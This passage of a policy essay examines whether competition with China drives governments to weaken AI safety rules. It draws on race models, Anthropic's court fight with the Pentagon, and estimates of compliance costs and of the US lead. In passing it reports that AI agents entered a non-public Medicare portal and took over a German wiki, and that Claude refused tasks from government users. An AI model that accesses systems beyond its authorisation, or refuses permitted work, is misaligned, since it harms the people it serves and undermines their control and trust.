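The argument for weak rules also depends on how many companies a country has. When there are several, some of the sales that one gains come from the others, and competition among them already lowers the price their country gets abroad. Sturm describes work by Althammer and Buchholz in which a government's best environmental policy becomes stricter as the number of domestic firms rises. The United States has several frontier developers, so the commercial reason for weak rules should be weaker there than in a country with only one.

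The argument also assumes that the government has no other way to help its companies. Barrett noted that the incentive to use environmental policy for trade purposes disappears if governments can tax or subsidise trade directly. Neary (2006), in *International Trade and the Environment*, reaches a similar conclusion for several kinds of market, finding that only limits on which policies a government can use justify departing from the best environmental rules. Governments that want strong AI companies have other tools, such as research money, cheap land and power, and government contracts. A government that can use them has no good economic reason to loosen its safety rules as well.

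The other tools have limits. Trade agreements restrict export subsidies, and a subsidy appears in the budget, unlike the harm from a missing safety rule. A subsidy is also a poor substitute for a weaker rule if the rule causes delay rather than expense. A company that must wait three months for a test result may not be able to make up that time with money. Even so, a government that says its rules must be weak because of foreign competition should be able to explain why it could not help its companies in a less dangerous way.

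Companies' ability to relocate, which worries Askell and colleagues, also doesn't necessarily lead to weak rules. In a classic model by Oates and Schwab, which Sturm describes, many small jurisdictions compete for capital and still set the right environmental standard, along with a zero tax on capital. Looser rules would attract investment, but the added pollution would harm residents more than the investment would benefit them. The result changes if governments need revenue and can raise it only through taxes that distort the economy. In Kim and Wilson's version, a government that has to tax wages loosens its environmental rules to attract capital and enlarge its tax base.

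Identical rules everywhere are not always better than competition. Ulph studied a federal government that sets environmental policy for two states without knowing how much harm pollution does in each. According to Sturm, imposing the same standard on both could easily leave them worse off than if they had competed. The gain in the worked example comes from both countries being strict when both have reason to be.

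### Racing for a decisive advantage

Trade models do not fit a race whose winner dominates the rest, because in them the prize is profit and a firm that loses some sales can win them back next year. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of such a race. Its players are development teams, but a government that sets the safety rules for its country's leading developer can count as one.

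There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Vance's fear of being "enslaved" to AI controlled by China implies an *e* close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

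When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks, but when μ is small, taking risks can make up for a lack of skill.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

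*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

and if μ is at least *e* × *n*, everyone chooses total safety. More rivals or more enmity therefore means less safety. Knowledge changes the result, so the model has two other cases: each team may know only its own capability, or all may know everyone's. With μ set to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
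|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The comparisons between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the right value of μ or *e* for AI. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely if they know nothing about capabilities, but only reduces it if they know more. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. In the model, however, extra teams can make a weak and reckless winner less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

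When everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, the best team always wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster if *e* = 1 and a 40% chance if *e* = 0.5. A larger lead lets the best team be more careful, which is one reason why some people who want safety rules also want their country to stay ahead.

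*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), complicates this argument. It finds that when states compete to deploy a dangerous military technology, information about rivals can lower the risk if states discover that they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they discover that they are close and compete harder. The article also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large increase in the chance of victory. If that is right, officials who describe AI as a winner-take-all race are describing one of the more dangerous kinds.

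### When making a technology safer backfires

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once. Real governments can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states that have this option.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology up to the limit of its knowledge. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest, but the state understands it less well, so it is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the danger disappears. A disaster gives both states −1, the winner gets 0, and the loser gets −*e*, with *e* again measuring enmity. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than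 suffer a disaster, but they may still risk one.

Safety research can make such a race *more* dangerous. If the most powerful version becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have held it back may decide to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It resembles a driver who goes faster after fitting better brakes. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the less capable version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. What happens then depends on the risk of the most powerful version available to each state:

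- **Above about 20%,** both states wait while one is ahead. If the other catches up, they deploy only the safer version.
- **Between about 17% and 20%,** the state that is behind waits, but the leader deploys the safer version, and if the two draw level both deploy the most powerful one.
- **Below about 17%,** both states deploy the most powerful version they have, whether they are ahead, behind or level.

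Research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move both states from caution to full deployment and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Further reductions in risk would lower that chance, because both states would already be using the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. They wrote in 2022 that major powers were holding back for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy the weapons while the remaining risks were large.

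More enmity between states never makes the race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Very hostile states deploy dangerous technology anyway, so a safety improvement is less likely to lead them to deploy technology they would otherwise avoid.

The danger comes from making a powerful system less risky while leaving governments free to use it, so the argument does not count against safety rules in general. A rule that forbids deployment until the risk is much lower does not create the same temptation, provided the government obeys it. A duty to test and repair models could create the danger if it covered companies' products but not the government's own use of the same models. This is a practical concern because many AI safety rules exempt military use.

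In the model, a bigger lead can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to win by taking risks, the state behind waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a state that is hostile and capable enough to have a chance may deploy a technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. The leader may then hurry as well, to end the contest before its rival causes a disaster. In that situation the race becomes safer if the state behind catches up, since it can then achieve the same performance with less risk.

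The United States and China could be in either situation. Holding China back would make the race safer if Chinese developers no longer had a realistic chance of winning, but more dangerous if they were desperate and still capable. Stafford and colleagues warn against focusing mainly on the size of the gap. They think it may work better to reduce enmity or give both sides reasons not to deploy a particularly risky technology.

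The model's main results also hold with more than two states, when a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it, and when even the highest level of knowledge leaves some danger. But the model assumes that states learn at a fixed rate and cannot learn faster by spending more. This is a large omission for AI, where governments and companies are spending heavily to learn faster.

### What the models leave out

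All of these models treat a government as one person with clear aims and good information. Sturm and Ulph (2002) reviewed conventional trade models in which well-informed governments maximise their country's welfare, and found little support for fears of a race to the bottom or for the usual proposals to address those fears. Sturm and Ulph then looked for a better explanation in models of politics and imperfect information.

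Real governments consist of agencies with different jobs. In the worked example, a trade ministry that counted only profits would favour lax rules however much harm they did, while a safety agency that counted only harm would favour strict rules however much they cost. Neither would calculate the country's net payoff, and the result would depend on which of them had the final say. The models assume that somebody does calculate it, but a government that wants its companies to win may have nobody who does.

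Elections also affect which rules a government chooses. Suppose lax rules would do harm of 800 at home, enough to make strict rules the better choice whatever the rival does. If most of that harm would come after the next election, a government that counted it at half its value, 400, would choose lax rules. Voters can also push a government towards strict rules, by punishing it after an accident or rewarding it for taking their fears seriously. We can't learn which pressure is stronger from a model in which governments care only about national welfare.

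The trade models also cover only one round, but governments deal with each other for years and can punish a broken promise if they can detect it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact that neither side would want to break, in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology.

For AI, the argument's most serious omission may be that a government can misjudge its rival. In the worked example, a government's best choice depends on what the other will do only in the range between 500 and 600, so its beliefs about the other rarely matter. They matter much more in a race for a decisive advantage. Trager and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much effort into performance and too little into safety.

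The first atomic bomb is an example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but some physicists on the project still worried about a catastrophe up to the first test. They had gone ahead partly because they feared that Nazi Germany was also building a bomb. But the German programme was far behind, and Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945.

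## How a government's roles as customer, backer and keeper of secrets affect its rules

Even a government that judges its foreign rival correctly may have other reasons to want weak rules for AI companies. It buys their products, sometimes owns their shares or takes a cut of their sales, and uses their models for secret work. The companies also know that officials worry about China, and they mention China when they oppose a rule.

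### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer like this can push for more safety by refusing to pay for untested models, or for less safety by refusing models that come with limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented example, because Anthropic's lawsuit made emails and internal memos public. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes many of them.

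American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. The terms of use were looser for the military than for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon accepted these limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and again when it signed the two-year agreement in July 2025.

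That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

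In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

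Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

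| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same acts, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, in California | Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
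| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

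She concluded that the law was about covert sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It instead used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

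Officials' behaviour also made Lin doubt that they feared sabotage. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, they had treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the White House discussed working with the company. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model, according to news reports cited in the order. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

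The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

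In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. Katsas and Rao had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but thought them irrelevant.

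The majority also took the Pentagon's practical worry more seriously than Lin had. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and there had been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas' concern that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the overseas operation.

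The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin had instead pointed out that the two limits had been in force for two years without trouble, and that the threats began only after the dispute became public.

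Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

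For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all other business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

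### Punishing restraint, or refusing an unreliable product

Anthropic's defenders think that a government competing with others punished a supplier for showing restraint. The best evidence for this is how far the measures went. If the Pentagon only wanted a reliable product, the president did not need to stop the federal housing finance agency from using Claude, and Hegseth did not need to tell contractors whom to deal with in their civilian work. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

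Other companies will have noticed Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. If a supplier that keeps limits can lose its contracts to one that drops them, the government is encouraging the race to the bottom it is supposed to prevent.

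The government's supporters reply that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military fights, not a company nobody elected, such as Anthropic. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks is up to the president and the secretary (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

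As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is a good reason to buy from someone else, since a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. The principle also matters beyond Anthropic, because another supplier might use its contracts to forbid military uses that most voters support.

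Both sides agree that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude. They disagree about whether it may also label Anthropic a security threat and keep Claude out of its contractors' work. The evidence favours Anthropic on the broadest measures, since the government could not defend Hegseth's ban on all business with the company. Keeping Claude out of contractors' work is harder to judge, because the Pentagon depends on its contractors' software and has some reason to care what is in it.

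The argument from democracy also depends on what "lawful" means. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it without Congress. For these weapons, "all lawful uses" therefore comes close to meaning whatever the Pentagon allows itself. A statute would be a more democratic limit than a company's terms of use, but without one, the contract was one of the few limits that the Pentagon could not change alone.

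The dispute was about procurement, so it is weak evidence about how the government regulates AI companies. It concerned Anthropic's limits on what a customer could do with Claude, rather than a safety rule for developers. A government that demands unrestricted military use could still require strict testing of the models everyone else uses. But the episode casts doubt on the idea that a government competing with others depends too heavily on its leading AI companies to act against them. Because the government cared about the outcome, it acted within days against a supplier whose product it admired.

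### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

In August 2025 the US government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, using grant money it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. According to Intel's announcement, the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The deal also cancelled conditions on $2.2 billion in earlier grants, under which the government could have reclaimed money or taken a share of profits.

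Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump, the government took its stake in Intel, and Tan kept his job. These events show how quickly a security complaint can lose its importance once officials have another interest in the company, though they don't prove there was a bargain. After the purchase, each $1 change in Intel's share price changed the value of the government's stake by about $433 million. Safety rules that limited the training of large models could reduce demand for chips and so lower the value of that stake.

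A government can also increase its control over a company by owning shares in it. ByteDance owns TikTok and is a leading AI developer. Chinese state bodies own 1% of its main domestic subsidiary and appoint one of the subsidiary's directors. The stake is too small to bring in much money, but it gives officials a say in the company's decisions.

The US government gained a direct financial interest in relaxing its limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In August it agreed to license the sales if Nvidia and its competitor AMD gave it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the administration turned the charge into a tariff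 on chips that pass through the United States. This change may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Money was probably not the main motive for allowing H20 sales to China. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But a government that charges for exceptions to a security rule earns more by granting more of them. Export controls restrict who may buy chips, not how carefully companies test their models, so the comparison with safety rules is indirect.

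### Military exemptions and secrecy

Many AI rules do not cover the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The act does apply if someone later uses such a system for ordinary policing or business, and it covers products sold for both military and civilian use. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

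The EU gives legal reasons for the exemption. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, according to the act's preamble. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that Europe weakened its rules to win a race. But it still allows a government to impose strict duties on companies while escaping them in its own most dangerous uses. Stafford and colleagues worried about this situation when they modelled partial safety improvements.

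A government can set separate rules for military AI. In October 2024 the Biden White House published a framework for national security agencies that forbade, among other things, removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the executive branch wrote these rules for itself, and outsiders have few ways to check whether agencies follow them.

Secrecy makes checking harder still. A civilian regulator can't learn from an accident it never hears about, and for decades America's nuclear weapons plants oversaw their own safety under similar secrecy. The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models has the same weakness, since much of it is secret. Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, publishing a test of a model's hacking skills might help an enemy use them.

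The public learned about the argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons because Anthropic objected and then went to court. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" has no reason to do either, and its work may stay secret for years.

### How companies use the China argument

At a Senate hearing in April 2018, a photographer photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included an answer in case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook. The answer was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same argument publicly the following year. Government departments sometimes make it on a company's behalf, as the Pentagon did when it opposed the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s.

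AI companies made this argument again in March 2025, when they sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies had no right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Google wanted a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and often ignored how misguided regulation harms national competitiveness.

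AI companies' arguments about China may be right even though the companies benefit from making them. But they have used these arguments against a break-up, copyright claims and state AI laws, which have little in common except that they would cost the companies money. Companies have also used concerns about China to support opposite policies. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports to keep America ahead. Two months later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. Each company's view of the national interest matched its commercial interest, since tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips.

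Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, and in September 2026 he backed a slower pace. More capable models or a different president may explain these changes in position, but competition with China can't explain them by itself, because it continued throughout.

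## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Whether he is right depends on how much a rule delays the companies that obey it, how long the lead is, and whether China would keep up its pace if American companies slowed down. Researchers have recently made rough estimates of all three.

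### Why rivalry may leave room for rules

Some people who take the contest with China seriously still think it is compatible with safety rules, partly because rivals in AI soon catch up. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but rivals could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country racing ahead also helps its rivals advance. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. But those leads depend on factories and hands-on expertise, while AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

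Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives figures for how quickly the American lead has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These dates make the argument look stronger than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared freely downloadable models with closed ones on 17 tests and found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. MMLU had also become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

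A government competing with others also has selfish reasons to demand secure models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can catch up overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies already guard their weights, which are worth billions of dollars. But a company has reason to spend only as much on security as it could lose from a theft, and the country could lose far more. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that frontier companies are not on course to keep out a hostile state without help.

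A country has little reason to sacrifice much for a lead that will soon vanish, and it has time to be careful if the lead will last. Sacks's remark makes most sense if a rival could use an advantage of a few months to do something irreversible.

### What testing and paperwork cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered state and federal proposals that would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He assumed that a company would spend $25 million on the same work and at least $25 billion on training a future model, so the work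 would cost 0.1% as much as the training. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this about tenfold, to 1%. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits.

Alexander compared this with an American advantage of about ten to one in compute, the processing power available for AI. A 2% increase in costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. He estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the 2% increase shortens the lead by three to six days. Even if the rules add 20%, ten times his estimate, the loss is one to two months.

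Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the money a company spends on compliance is a poor measure of how much safety rules slow it down. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the rest of the company by much more than 2.5%. Safety reviewers would likewise make engineers wait, and the extra compliance work might put off talented young researchers the companies want to hire. Krishnan also expects the rules to grow, as financial rules did after 2008 and aviation rules did after the attacks of September 2001. He still agrees with most of Alexander's individual points and supports some of the rules, including tests before release.

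Krishnan is right that delay matters more than money here, though Alexander's 1% did include some delay. But the Facebook comparison doesn't give a number either. Better evidence comes from industries and countries where regulators already make companies wait.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public and keep its answers within the Communist Party's political limits. Abiri reports that the first assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The first companies through a new process may therefore wait far longer than later ones. China has accepted these delays mainly for political reasons, even though American officials fear it will never wait.

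American drug reviews also became faster while regulation stayed in place. According to Abiri, the median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the regulator fund reviews with fees from companies, and about 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. He takes this as evidence that well-funded regulators with fixed deadlines need not be slow. But a review of almost ten months would still use up the entire lead that Sacks described.

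Abiri's other evidence is mostly about cost. He cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets than to its privacy and competition rules. Both findings are good reasons to doubt that regulation necessarily ruins an industry. But a steelmaker that installs a filter three months late can still sell steel, so the findings are weaker evidence about a contest in which a three-month delay might matter.

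### Rivals' tests and the cost of accidents

American companies would not be the only ones paying for safety tests, because DeepSeek has started to pay for some too. It commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, an outside group that designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results without giving DeepSeek a veto. Other Chinese developers may not follow. Anthropic found that only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025.

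Accidents also delay AI companies. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of Astra 6.1 had set OpenAI back by weeks to months by October 2026. OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, which had got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and turned a German software wiki into their own message board. Parrack compares a developer to a long-distance runner, who may finish sooner by starting more slowly. The argument holds only if safety rules would have prevented these setbacks, and nobody has shown that they would. But a regulated company should be compared with an unregulated one that sometimes loses time to accidents.

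### How far ahead the United States is

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two used non-public tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics competitions. It scored 32% on difficult hacking tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

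The model looked only about two months behind on tests that DeepSeek had chosen. But Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months.

Other researchers have used different methods. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, took each open-weight model's release date and looked for the first closed model to have reached the same score on one fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results in Japanese. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis,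 starts from an average that the research group Epoch AI calculated.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, public and private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, average over time | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
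| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-weight models on the day of release | Mostly 2–6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, so a model may do better on a public test than on work it has never seen. The choice of models to compare also matters. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but so are some American models, such as Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind.

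Raschka gives the shortest estimate of a leading Chinese model's lag, at 64 days between the release of a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the Kimi model came fourth in the world on a general ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, and that DeepSeek came second on a cybersecurity test. However, Raschka counts from each model's public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

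People with a stake in the answer give similar figures. Sacks's estimate is six to nine months, and gentic.news reports that Amodei predicted China would match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within 12 months. A lead of six to 12 months is therefore a fair working assumption, though it may be shorter.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's figures show it widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly steady. The Decoder suspects that CAISI, as a government agency, has a political agenda. Mozilla has one too, since it promotes open models.

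### How much China gains by following

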